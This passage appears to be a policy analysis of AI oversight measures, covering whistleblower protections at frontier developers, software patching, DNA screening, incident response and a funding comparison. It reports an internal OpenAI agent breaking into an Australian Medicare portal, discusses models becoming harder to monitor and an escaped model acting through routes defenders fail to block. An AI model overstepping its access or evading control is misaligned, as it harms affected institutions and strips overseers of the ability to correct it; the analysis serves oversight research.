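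Fame probably distorts the sample too. A company that thanks an employee and fixes the fault seldom makes the news, so the retaliation rate may be higher in this sample than among whistleblowers in general. The anonymity rate is very likely too low, since a named person makes a better story. Even a random sample of 30 would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points on a figure of 60%. The finding about insiders is more reliable, because the US financial markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), also found that most of its whistleblowers (62%) were insiders.

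Frontier developers differ from most of the organisations in the sample, whose median size was about 38,000 employees. AI research is a small field where people expect to work with each other again. Social pressure discouraged at least 47% of the whistleblowers in the sample, and it may well be stronger in AI. Well-paid researchers also have more to lose, though they can find another job more easily than most people if other developers are willing to hire a whistleblower.

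### A company hotline or an outside office

SB 53 already requires large frontier developers to run an internal channel through which certain employees can report dangers anonymously. The developer must give the person who made the report monthly updates on its investigation. An internal channel is useful because the people who run it understand the technology, confidential information stays inside the company, and the company can correct a fault the same day. But the company being accused also decides what to investigate and when to stop.

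In Beri and Baker's sample, half of the whistleblowers first reported to someone inside the organisation. By their last report, at least 83% had gone outside. This suggests that internal channels often fail, but the sample consists of famous cases, so it probably misses problems that a hotline solved quietly.

An outside office is slower and knows less about the company, but it doesn't depend on the company's goodwill. It can compare whistleblower reports from several developers and notice when the same evaluator or type of test appears repeatedly. It needs technical staff, secure systems and the power to demand documents to be useful.

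Anonymity may be harder to protect than it seems in either type of channel. If only five people saw a test result, the developer can guess who reported it. An outside office could reduce this problem by asking for that record along with many others during a routine inspection. If inspectors regularly ask for random records, the developer can't tell whether a report prompted the request.

The two channels work best together, with employees free to choose either one first. A regulator could also give an assigned auditor the hotline's log, which would show when each warning arrived and what the company did about it. If an auditor had read such a log at OpenAI, and it had included the warnings about monitoring, the auditor could have raised them before the breach. The lawmakers wrote that OpenAI's August reply to an earlier letter from Congress did not mention those warnings.

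### Rewards, and lessons from finance

The SEC pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties that result from their reports. Between 2010 and 2023 the programme recovered more than $4 billion in penalties. That total doesn't show how much the SEC would have recovered without paying rewards.

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined who first exposed each of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies from 1996 to 2004. No single group dominated. Employees exposed about a sixth of the cases, more than either the SEC or the companies' auditors. In health care, employees exposed 41% of cases, compared with 14% in other industries. Health-care companies often bill the government, and a federal law gives people who expose fraud against the government a share of the money it recovers.

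Rewards probably explain part of that difference, though health care may differ in other ways. Fraud is also easier to report than many AI dangers because it is plainly illegal, it leaves evidence such as invoices, and a court can calculate the loss. An employee who thinks a developer has tested a model too narrowly has a much weaker claim to a reward.

A percentage reward is also worth little when the fine is small. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, so a reward of 10–30% would be at most $100,000–$300,000, while Kokotajlo stood to lose nearly $2 million. For a 30% reward to match that loss, the penalty would have to be about $6.7 million even if the whistleblower were certain to succeed. If she expected a one-in-five chance of success, the penalty would have to be about $33 million. Beri and Baker suggest paying AI whistleblowers a higher percentage than the SEC does, unless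 penalties are already large enough. They add that the reward should be smaller than the penalty, because otherwise the whistleblower and the company could arrange a violation and share the profit.

Some people fear that rewarding whistleblowers will attract false reports or weaken moral motives. The experimental evidence on motives conflicts, according to a review that Beri and Baker cite. Beri and Baker argue that the number of false reports matters less than how often those reports succeed, because a company that expects a fine whether or not it obeys the rules has less reason to obey them.

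The quality of the office that handles tips is very important. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year and gave awards to 47 people. Awards can follow from much older tips and only large penalties qualify, so the ratio isn't a success rate. Critics say that only 30–50 staff sort all the tips, or roughly 500–830 each per year. An AI office would receive far fewer tips, since there are only a handful of frontier developers, but each tip might take weeks to check.

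A philanthropic funder can pay for lawyers, for independent advice on whether a worry is serious, and perhaps for living costs after a dismissal. This support would help at the first step, when the engineer doesn't know whom she is allowed to ask. The funder can't impose penalties, and it would be unwise to pay people for company secrets.

### What the legal texts protect

| | SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Amendment to the defence bill |
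|---|---|---|---|
| Danger that an employee may report | A catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | A "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security | Nearly the same as the Act |
| Who gets protection | Employees whose job includes assessing or managing the gravest risks | AI employees | Employees and contractors |
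| Status in early December 2026 | In force since January | Introduced in May 2025, not law | Introduced in June 2026, not law |

The thresholds matter in practice. Suppose an employee believes that a model could help a criminal gang shut down a hospital's computers, and that ten patients might die. This danger is substantial and specific but falls well below SB 53's threshold of 50. The employee would also struggle to estimate the number of deaths. SB 53 does protect reports that a developer has broken SB 53 itself, whatever the expected damage, so the engineer with the missing test might have a second route.

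Federal law has used the "substantial and specific" standard to protect government employees for decades, and courts haven't required a catastrophe before an employee may speak, as Sayidali and colleagues note. But the word "specific" probably excludes a general fear that the next model will be too powerful. Some safety researchers' deepest worries are of this kind, but a law that protected every statement of such fears would be hard to apply.

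SB 53's limit on who is protected may matter as much as its threshold. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards. A product engineer or data-centre technician who found the missing test might not qualify, because managing grave risks isn't part of their job. California's general whistleblower law would still protect them if they reported an illegal act.

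Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, and he and Senator Chris Coons then proposed similar protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The Act would protect reports made inside or outside the company and stop companies from using contracts to force disputes into private arbitration. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the House had passed its version of the defence bill, while the Senate's had only cleared committee. The final text had not appeared by 4 December, so it was still unclear whether the amendment would be included. If Congress passes neither proposal before it ends in early January, supporters will have to reintroduce them in the next Congress.

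Neither proposal would by itself create an office that could test a claim about a model, but three newer bills might. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that would have advanced models evaluated and could block dangerous ones. One, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside the companies, where employees could easily speak to them. But it is only a discussion draft, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

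### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR in the investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and Balesni had also worked on that investigation. Wang was a programme manager.

OpenAI said that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no details (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), it suspected them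 of leaking model designs to an outside expert. Constantin adds that OpenAI had reportedly checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research.

The three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. In a letter published on 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, also deny being the source of a press article about model designs that are harder to monitor. Each of them described a different reason or circumstance:

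- Korbak said OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job.
- Wang said the reason given was that she had accessed an executive's email. The company had given her that access for recruiting, and she had asked for its removal. She says she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.
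- Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping models possible to monitor. He says he removed sensitive details from what he shared and that senior people supported the work. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety above its near-term interests.

Both accounts could be partly true. People use disappearing messages to hide leaks, but also out of ordinary caution. OpenAI had reason to worry about leaks, because the dismissals followed the arrest of one of its engineers for allegedly bugging a room where executives met. But the company has published no evidence against the three, and they write that nobody raised with them one of the circulating allegations, which concerns a board-level memo. Outsiders can't yet tell whether OpenAI retaliated. An independent office with access to the messages could find out, and if the dismissals were justified, its finding would help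 OpenAI more than the company's own statements have.

The dismissals may discourage other employees even if OpenAI was right. Korbak and colleagues write that conduct that had seemed normal a month earlier became grounds for dismissal, so the remaining employees had to guess what was allowed. They asked OpenAI to clarify how staff may work with outside safety organisations. This would cost almost nothing, and a regulator could require it of every developer that admits auditors.

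On 29 October, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI to promise not to fire employees for sharing safety information. They called the three "apparent whistleblowers", but the three mainly describe doing their jobs, not reporting a violation. SB 53 protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, and METR is none of these. A law meant to support outside audits should therefore protect employees' disclosures to an accredited auditor during an audit.

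### How many people know

Whether a secret comes out depends heavily on how many people share it. If n people know of a breach and each independently reports it with chance r, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − r)^n

Suppose each witness to a breach independently has a 5% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports is about 64% with 20 witnesses, but only 14% with three. Doubling each witness's chance to 10%, perhaps through better legal protection, raises these figures to 88% and 27%. Each of three witnesses would need a 29% chance of reporting to match the 64% for 20 witnesses.

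Assuming that witnesses decide independently overstates the chance of a report, because colleagues hear the same rumours and watch what happens to the first person who speaks. Suppose that in half of companies everyone is too frightened to report, while in the other half each witness's chance of reporting, r, is 10%. The average is still 5%, but the chance that at least one of 20 witnesses reports falls from 64% to 44%. With three witnesses it stays at about 14%. A dismissal that frightens colleagues can therefore undo much of the protection of having many witnesses.

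An outside office also has to be able to confirm what witnesses report. In the earlier inspection example, deterring a breach took a 25% chance of detection. With 20 independent witnesses, the office would have to confirm about 39% of true reports to reach that level. With only three witnesses, the chance of detection would fall short of 25% even if the office confirmed every true report.

A developer that wants to hide test results will therefore show them to few people, and it can choose people with a lot of unsold equity. Honest developers also limit access, to prevent theft, so a small group is not itself a sign of bad faith. A regulator could still require that several named people from different departments see the results of every dangerous-capability test, which would enlarge the group without making anything public.

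### When AI systems do the research

The number of witnesses is likely to fall as AI systems take over more of the work. If three people supervising AI agents replace a team of 20 who ran a developer's safety tests, the chance of a report falls from 64% to 14% with r unchanged. This can happen even if nobody planned it. The three who remain may also be senior staff with more to lose.

AI agents might replace some of the lost witnesses. They can read far more records than a person can, and an honest developer could catch mistakes by instructing them to flag missing results. But a thousand copies of one model are likely to react similarly to the same evidence, so they may count as little more than one witness. The developer also chooses their training and instructions, so one that conceals breaches could train them to ignore certain files.

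People may also understand less of what they supervise. Korbak and colleagues warn that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, partly because their written reasoning is a fragile guide to what they are doing. A supervisor who can't follow how the agents ran a test may not realise there is anything to report.

Records that the developer can't secretly alter would help, since an outside inspector could read them even if nobody came forward. So would keeping people involved. The SAFE AI Act would let CAISI, the US government's evaluation centre, require developers to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Its sponsors want to control how fast AI improves itself, but the requirement would also keep some people in a position to notice a breach. Without such measures, whistleblower laws are likely to become less useful as models become more dangerous.

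### Where a channel helps and where it does harm

Even if a developer keeps its word, a whistleblower channel can catch mistakes that busy managers have ignored. The main drawbacks are false alarms, leaks and more guarded discussion, and an incompetent office could do honest companies real damage. Suppose an office receives 40 reports a year about honest developers, and four concern real faults. If it upholds three of those four but also wrongly upholds 10% of the other 36, more than half of the complaints it upholds will be mistaken. If it wrongly upholds only 2%, about a fifth will be mistaken.

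An official whistleblower channel makes leaks easier to control. The law can protect reports to a vetted office without protecting publication of model designs, and employees with a safe channel have less reason to go to a journalist. But an office that collected secrets from every developer would attract thieves, so it should take only the documents it needs.

Guarded discussion is harder to measure. Researchers who think a colleague may report any half-formed worry could stop writing their worries down. This would do the most harm at a developer where people had talked openly. But fear of being fired also makes people guarded, and Korbak and colleagues describe this as the danger at OpenAI. A ban on retaliation places little burden on an honest developer beyond defending itself against weak claims, so it is close to a no-regret measure. Large rewards for whistleblowers are riskier because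 they give colleagues a financial reason to suspect each other.

When a developer backs away from a commitment under pressure, much of the change is already public, and a whistleblower mainly adds the reasons for it. Messages from inside OpenAI could show how staff had read the disputed clause before GPT-5.3-Codex came out. Backing away from a commitment often breaks no law, so a standard based on danger helps much more in these cases than one based on violations. An employee could warn that weakening a safeguard had created a specific danger without having to prove that the developer was obliged to keep the safeguard.

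A whistleblower channel is potentially most valuable when a developer conceals breaches, because it may be the only way to learn of a result that isn't in any record an auditor would think to request. An employee who tells auditors which file to request can make an ordinary audit effective. But a developer that conceals breaches will try to limit how many employees know about them, so a funder shouldn't count on receiving a report. The channel costs little enough to be worth funding anyway. Twenty specialists at an assumed $250,000 each would cost $5 million a year, about as much as one of the most thorough audits that now seem possible.

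Whistleblowers often report late. In the cases where Beri and Baker could date the end of continuing wrongdoing, the wrongdoing had typically lasted about three years. A frontier developer may release several models in a single year, so a whistleblower may end a breach only after a dangerous model has reached the public.

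## Testing preparations that need no help from developers

If a dangerous model reaches the public before anyone reports it, the harm it does will depend partly on how well hospitals, software maintainers and government offices have prepared. Preparedness means measures that people other than the developers take to limit the harm when somebody misuses a model or the model fails. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) made an early case for preparedness, observing that many approaches to AI risk involve looking for harmful abilities in models and then changing how developers build or release them.

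Those approaches don't cover developers that do not take part. The post *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* points out that safeguards are neither mandatory nor failsafe. Some developers release models without any, users can cheaply strip them from others, and thieves could steal a model with poorly protected weights. A well-defended hospital computer is just as hard to break into whether the developer lied, gave way to pressure, made an honest mistake or never promised anything.

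### Why intentions matter less here

Let p be the chance that a dangerous fault gets past the developer, L the loss that follows if nobody has prepared, and f the share of that loss that a preparation prevents. The preparation is worth

V = p × f × L − C

As before, let L be 1,000 units and C be 3, and let p, the chance that a fault gets past the developer, be 2% for an honest developer and 10% for one that conceals breaches. A preparation with an f of 20% would be worth 1 unit with the honest developer and 17 with the concealing one. The check would be worth 3 with the honest developer and −1 with the concealing one. A developer can hide faults from an evaluator, but nothing it hides can make repairing a computer useless.

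With these figures, the preparation is not worth its cost if p is below 1.5%. In practice it would usually have other benefits, because ordinary criminals also attack hospitals and most epidemics are natural.

### Repairing software

A software flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in a program that an attacker can exploit in ways its owner did not intend. AI has made such flaws much easier to find. The security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 newly published flaws in 2026 by 13 November, according to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026). Another count gives 48,150 for all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of what the firm is seeing to AI-assisted searching.

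Repair is much slower. In April Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which uses its Mythos model to look for flaws in critical software. Anthropic reports some of these flaws to the maintainers of open-source programs, whose code anyone can read and use. The table compares figures from May and November. Coopersmith (2026) passed on the May figures to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and the November figures come from Anthropic (2026).

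| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Open-source projects concerned | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At that pace the maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the November backlog, even if nobody reported another flaw.

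VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, gives a harsher count in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It finds only 217 fixes, and only 15 new ones since early September, when Anthropic's list of suspected flaws grew by 11,813. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that the 217 are findings marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, while the 629 include patches from maintainers who never answered the report. Neither figure includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft quietly fix in their own products. The backlog probably looks worse than it is, because 3,225 of the reports went to maintainers without an outside check and some will be false alarms. Even by the higher count, though, seven in eight reported flaws have no known patch.

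The delay begins with checking whether suspected flaws are real. In November, Anthropic had 37,966 suspected flaws, and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes the company's human capacity to validate findings as the bottleneck. When reports are sent without this check, maintainers have to do it themselves. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published Anthropic reports and confirmed six as minor.

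Paying for more searching would therefore mostly add to the backlog of unfixed flaws. The money should go to people who confirm flaws, then write and test the patches. Cornelißen runs a small search effort that checks every finding before reporting it, and says that maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings. That result is self-reported and covers only 15 projects, but it supports the same conclusion. If one engineer could check and repair a flaw a week, clearing Anthropic's backlog would take about 89 years of work. Assuming each engineer costs $250,000 a year, that would cost about $22 million, and a funder could start hiring immediately.

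AI may reduce that cost, though perhaps not yet for the hardest flaws. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious and complicated flaws. A patch counted as a success only if it closed every known route of attack without wrongly changing what the program did, and few patches succeeded. The models often closed one route and left others open. A patch that passes its tests but leaves the program open to attack is worse than an obvious failure. Later models may do better, and the study left out easy flaws.

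A patch protects only those who install it. It can endanger the rest, because attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that the company's researchers counted 141 flaws that attackers had exploited in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025. They attributed the rise mainly to attackers quickly turning high-risk flaws into working attacks, rather than to a surge in previously unknown ones. Hospitals and water companies often can't install a patch the week it comes out, because they have to test it first on equipment that must keep running. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, say that American critical infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can safeguard it. Grants for testing and installing patches there may do more good than grants for writing them.

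Operators don't have to fix every flaw. VulnCheck estimates that attackers use about 1.4% of them, a share that has held steady, and operators can start with those. But if the number of flaws doubles and the share stays the same, operators will have twice as many exploited flaws to fix.

This work depends very little on any one developer's goodwill. VulnCheck could attribute only 442 of the year's published flaws, about 0.5%, to Anthropic, so the search for flaws would continue if Anthropic withdrew.

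### Biological defence

Someone who used a model's advice to build a dangerous virus would still need the virus's genetic material, and most laboratories order synthetic DNA from specialist companies. Companies that screen their orders compare each sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. This screening makes it harder to turn the advice into a weapon, whichever model the advice came from.

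The software exists, so a company can begin screening within months, but passing a law that requires every company to screen takes longer. As of 2025, no American law required all sellers to screen. In an experiment made public in 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used simple disguises to order fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, and 36 sent them. Proper screening by 95% of sellers would protect less than that figure suggests, because a patient attacker could look for one of the other 5%.

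AI can also help disguise a DNA order. Microsoft researchers reported in 2025 that AI tools could redesign toxic proteins so that screening software often missed them. An update to the software then caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work, but it may need updating again each time the design tools improve. Attackers could also split an order among several companies or make the DNA on their own machine. Screening seems most useful against people with limited skill, who are also the people a model's advice would help most.

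Governments can also pay for early warning in case an attack succeeds anyway. Laboratories can test sewage and hospital samples for traces of disease before many people seek treatment. If infections double every three days, a warning 12 days earlier comes four doublings sooner, when one sixteenth as many people have caught the disease. Sewage testing found poliovirus in London in 2022. Health officials offered extra vaccine doses to young children across the city, and nobody there is known to have been paralysed.

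That programme was looking for polio. A laboratory looking for an unexpected engineered virus has to read all the genetic material in a sample, which costs more and may not detect a disease until many people have it. Many countries set up sewage testing within months during the Covid-19 pandemic, so a network can grow fairly quickly if the laboratories exist.

Early warning only gives a government more time to respond. Scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, but no regulator authorised a fully tested vaccine until that December, so a government also needs masks, cleaner indoor air and spare hospital capacity for the months in between. The evidence for these measures comes from natural outbreaks and staged tests, since there has been no known AI-assisted epidemic. But even if a government overestimated the danger from AI, it would still have better protection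 against influenza.

### Responding to an incident

A 2026 breach in Australia is a useful test of how far a government can respond without the developer. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. In the early hours of 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The agent lacked some safeguards that OpenAI gives its public models.

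OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible, at an address meant for tips from the public. Its staff first saw the email about 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email.

The Prime Minister's office learned of the breach 92 days after it happened. OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice it and another 29 to send the email, and the Australian government took the last nine. A duty officer who answered day and night would have saved at most those nine days. A legal duty to report within 15 days, like California's, would have saved about two weeks if it had covered this case and the 15 days had started on 12 August. Only better detection, by OpenAI or by Australia, could have saved the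 rest.

The damage was small. The government said the agent had reached no personal information, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), and the deputy prime minister compared the portal's protection to a fence that was not very high. But Australia's own security agencies missed the breach, and an official inquiry has to ask why. That failure should worry other governments more than the damage, because Australia might never have known about the breach if OpenAI had chosen to conceal it.

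An agency needs records of what happens on its own systems, alarms that somebody watches, a contact point with staff on duty, and an official who is allowed to disconnect a service without asking first. A government can set up the contact point in weeks, while good monitoring of old systems may take a year or more. With all of these in place, the government can close a portal before it knows who broke in.

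Officials responding to an incident will still need the developer's help to explain it fully. ABC News reports that the Australian government was not confident it knew what the agent had been doing until OpenAI briefed officials on 22 September. OpenAI had the records of the agent's instructions and its attempts on other systems. Without the developer's help, officials can still limit the damage, but they may not know where else to look.

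### Filing the plans in advance

Mengesha argues that safety policies put too much of their extra effort into prevention and too little into coordinating a response when prevention fails. If 100 dangerous attempts each have an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one does is 63%. Companies neglect response coordination because each would pay for its own preparations while everyone shared the benefits. Mengesha accepts that prevention still matters most for risks to human survival, and wants additional spending to go to response without cutting what governments already spend.

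Mengesha proposes the registry mentioned earlier as a possible source for robust decision making. A public authority would keep a library of emergency scenarios chosen by an independent panel with rotating members. AI companies would file response plans stating what would trigger each response and what resources stood ready for it, and operators of infrastructure such as power grids would file them too. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. A company with good plans could receive public contracts or computing time, and one that failed to act on its own trigger could forfeit a bond. Mengesha borrows parts of this design from older systems, such as the international health rules that give countries a deadline for reporting outbreaks.

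A developer's filed plan is still a promise, and the date on it would expose a retreat but not prevent one. The bond is an improvement if it is large enough to meet the same deterrence condition as a fine. If withdrawing a model for a week costs $50 million and the panel would catch a failure to act half the time, the bond has to be at least $100 million. A company that expects to pay it will try to file triggers that are vague or so extreme that they never apply. If only the developer can observe the trigger, a developer that conceals breaches won't report it.

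Plans from organisations other than developers look more dependable. A hospital or a cloud company usually has no reason to hide an attack on itself, except perhaps fear of embarrassment, and an exercise can test whether it can carry out the plan it filed. Mengesha warns that organisations may file impressive plans they lack the means or the intention to carry out. An unannounced drill would expose a lack of means better than a lack of intention. In the Australian case, a rehearsed plan could have given OpenAI a better contact than a public inbox. The minimum version of the registry needs only a set of scenarios, willing participants, a reviewing body and regular exercises, so a funder could pay for a trial without waiting for a law.

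### The case for resilience

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) go further than Mengesha and would put preparedness at the centre of AI policy. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they call advanced AI transformative but expect the pace of its effects to depend more on human and organisational change than on progress in the models. They favour a broad portfolio of defences in which alignment is only one part. They consider resilience, society's ability to absorb shocks and recover, the most neglected part and say it "must become central". They made this case while announcing a new non-profit that will study such questions, so they have an interest in how the argument is received.

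The claim about pace comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025. They argue that where safety matters, organisations adopt AI decades after researchers invent it, partly because models that do well in tests can fail in use. For example, a commercial tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seemed accurate in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

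If this is right, society has more time to prepare than the speed of AI progress suggests. But slow organisations are also slow to defend themselves. A hospital that takes years to adopt a diagnostic tool may take months to install a patch, while attackers can adopt new tools without waiting for approval. The repair figures from 2026 are consistent with this concern. They support the view that resilience is neglected, but also give some reason to doubt that society can build it in time by ordinary means.

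### When there is no second chance

Most preparations depend on people surviving the failure and remaining in charge. If a model escaped human control and could defeat any response, or helped someone do irreversible harm, f would be close to zero and a larger budget would hardly raise it. If disasters of this kind made up 90% of the expected loss from AI, a preparation that halved all the other harm would remove only 5% of the total.

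Defenders of preparedness can reply that an escaped model would still have to act through things that people own. It would need computers to run on and probably money. To spread a disease, it would also need somebody to make the DNA. Repairs and screening close some of these routes beforehand, so they are partly prevention. The first models to escape may also be clumsy enough for a well-rehearsed team to shut down.

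This reply is reasonable for the near future but gets weaker as models improve. Suppose a model could use any of 20 routes and defenders have a 95% chance of blocking each one. If the routes are independent, the defenders have only a 36% chance of blocking all 20. The UK institute's test of GPT-6.2 Astra also suggests that models are getting good at finding routes nobody planted. Somebody who believes most of the risk is irreversible should therefore spend most of their money on measures that can stop a model before it gets out. Preparedness would still be worth funding for the remaining risk, but it would not justify allowing a dangerous model to be built.

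### Whether developers would take less care

People sometimes take more risks when they have better protection, which economists call moral hazard. Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American car-safety rules had saved no lives overall because drivers had become less careful. Later research on seat-belt laws mostly found that the laws saved lives, with little sign of worse driving. However, drivers risk their own lives, whereas most of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people outside the company that developed it.

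That difference makes moral hazard less of a concern in one way. A developer that expects to pay for little of the damage already has little financial reason to be careful, and the prospect of a smaller disaster hardly changes that. Strict liability for the full harm would increase the concern, because better defences would then reduce what the developer owes.

If a preparation prevents a share f of the loss from each failure, extra carelessness cancels the benefit once it makes failures 1 ÷ (1 − f) times as frequent. The failure rate would have to double to cancel the benefit of a preparation that prevents half the loss, but rise by only a quarter, say from 4% to 5%, for one that prevents 20%. Weak preparations that people believe to be strong are therefore the most likely to backfire.

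A developer might rely on such a belief in its own risk assessments, arguing that a model with dangerous biological knowledge is safe to release because DNA companies screen their orders, much as some developers already point to rivals' models. A regulator could forbid this argument unless the developer showed that the screening works against people using its model. A levy on developers to fund public defences would also keep some of the cost on them. But if the levy rose with each incident a developer reported, it would give developers another reason not to report.

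## Comparing the measures and deciding what to fund first

A funder who accepts all this evidence still has to divide one budget among the measures. The table below shows the net benefit of spending the same amount on each measure, in multiples of that amount. A 3 means that a measure's benefits exceed all its costs by three times the amount spent. The figures are illustrative because nobody has measured them, but a reader who disagrees with one can change it and see whether the choice changes too.

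| Measure | Keeps its word | Gives way under pressure | Conceals breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge with self-reporting | 6 | 1 | −3 |
| Developer-paid auditor | 5 | 3 | −2 |
| Assigned auditor | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Compute monitoring | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Whistleblower office | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Preparedness | 3 | 3 | 3 |

### Where the figures come from

**Pledge with self-reporting (6, 1, −3).** A developer that keeps its word carries out each new promise without having to show outsiders its secrets. The 6 is generous because most leading developers already have safety frameworks, so the money would have to secure precise new promises, such as numerical limits on named tests. The second score is only 1 because outsiders usually notice when developers back away from a promise but seldom get the decision reversed. The third is −3 on the assumption that reassuring reports persuade some legislators not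 to pay for inspectors. Brundage and colleagues write that letting companies assess themselves has "a checkered track record in many industries".

**Developer-paid auditor (5, 3, −2).** Anthropic and OpenAI each invited outsiders to attack their monitoring, and the outsiders found new weaknesses both times, so an auditor can be very useful to a willing company. An auditor is less useful when the company can narrow the audit before a launch, and a developer that is concealing problems can use a clean report to help hide them. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms of engagement to stop companies shopping for a favourable auditor, which might raise the middle score.

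**Assigned auditor (4, 7, 2).** The 7 is the highest figure in the table and rests mainly on the pollution audits in Gujarat. In *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) estimated that proper audits and back-checks cost about $580 more per plant each year. They valued the resulting fall in pollution at about $7,275 per plant. But they had to base the value of cleaner air and water on pollution charges in China and Colombia, and they could not rule out that the scheme left society no better off.

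The same experiment also tested more frequent inspections, which were less successful. The regulator inspected a random half of a larger group of plants about 3.1 times a year instead of 1.4. It cited these plants for more violations and threatened more of them with closure, but it did not impose significantly more of the costly penalties, and pollution did not fall significantly. The 7 therefore depends on somebody being able to punish a developer for what the auditor finds. The 2 is low because even an honest auditor sees little without deep access.

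**Compute monitoring (1, 4, 5).** An honest developer gains little from compute monitoring beyond proof of its honesty. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes checks that could begin within about a year. For example, timed signals could flag chips that seem to have moved, and inspectors would visit only the sites with flagged chips. Visits can also fail. US prosecutors allege that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro showed inspectors non-working replicas, with serial-number stickers, in place of servers already smuggled to China.

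A domestic developer would find that kind of deception harder to sustain. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) distinguishes companies that cheat from hostile states, and thinks existing chip security could in principle stop most of what a company would try. Even so, the 5 applies only to breaches that use a lot of computing, such as a secret training run.

**Whistleblower office (2, 4, 5).** Beri and Baker call such programmes a possible "force multiplier", because tips help officials enforce other rules. In at least 40% of their cases, the whistleblower doubted that anyone would act on the report. The score of 5 holds only if the office has enough staff to act and there are more than a few witnesses.

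**Preparedness (3, 3, 3).** The three figures are equal because preparations don't depend on what the developer intended. This is a simplification. In an earlier example, preparation was worth more against a concealing developer because such a developer lets more faults through. Raising the last figure to 5 would not change any of the choices below.

### Three rules, three answers

Suppose a funder thinks developers have an 80% chance of keeping their word, a 15% chance of giving way and a 5% chance of concealing breaches. The expected value of the pledge is then 0.8 × 6 + 0.15 × 1 − 0.05 × 3, or 4.8.

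| Measure | Expected value at 80, 15 and 5% | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge with self-reporting | **4.8** | −3 | 8 |
| Developer-paid auditor | 4.35 | −2 | 7 |
| Assigned auditor | 4.35 | 2 | **3** |
| Compute monitoring | 1.65 | 1 | 5 |
| Whistleblower office | 2.45 | 2 | 4 |
| Preparedness | 3 | **3** | 4 |

The pledge ranks first by expected value, preparedness by maximin, and the assigned auditor by minimax regret. All three rankings use the same table. Supporters of the different rules disagree about how much weight to give results that seem unlikely, so more evidence about the measures would not necessarily lead them to agree.

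The pledge and the developer-paid auditor fail the no-regret test because both do harm if the developer conceals breaches. The other four measures pass. The whistleblower office dominates compute monitoring, but only by one unit in one column. Dropping compute monitoring would still be a mistake for anyone who can fund both, because chip records can expose a secret training run that no employee reports.

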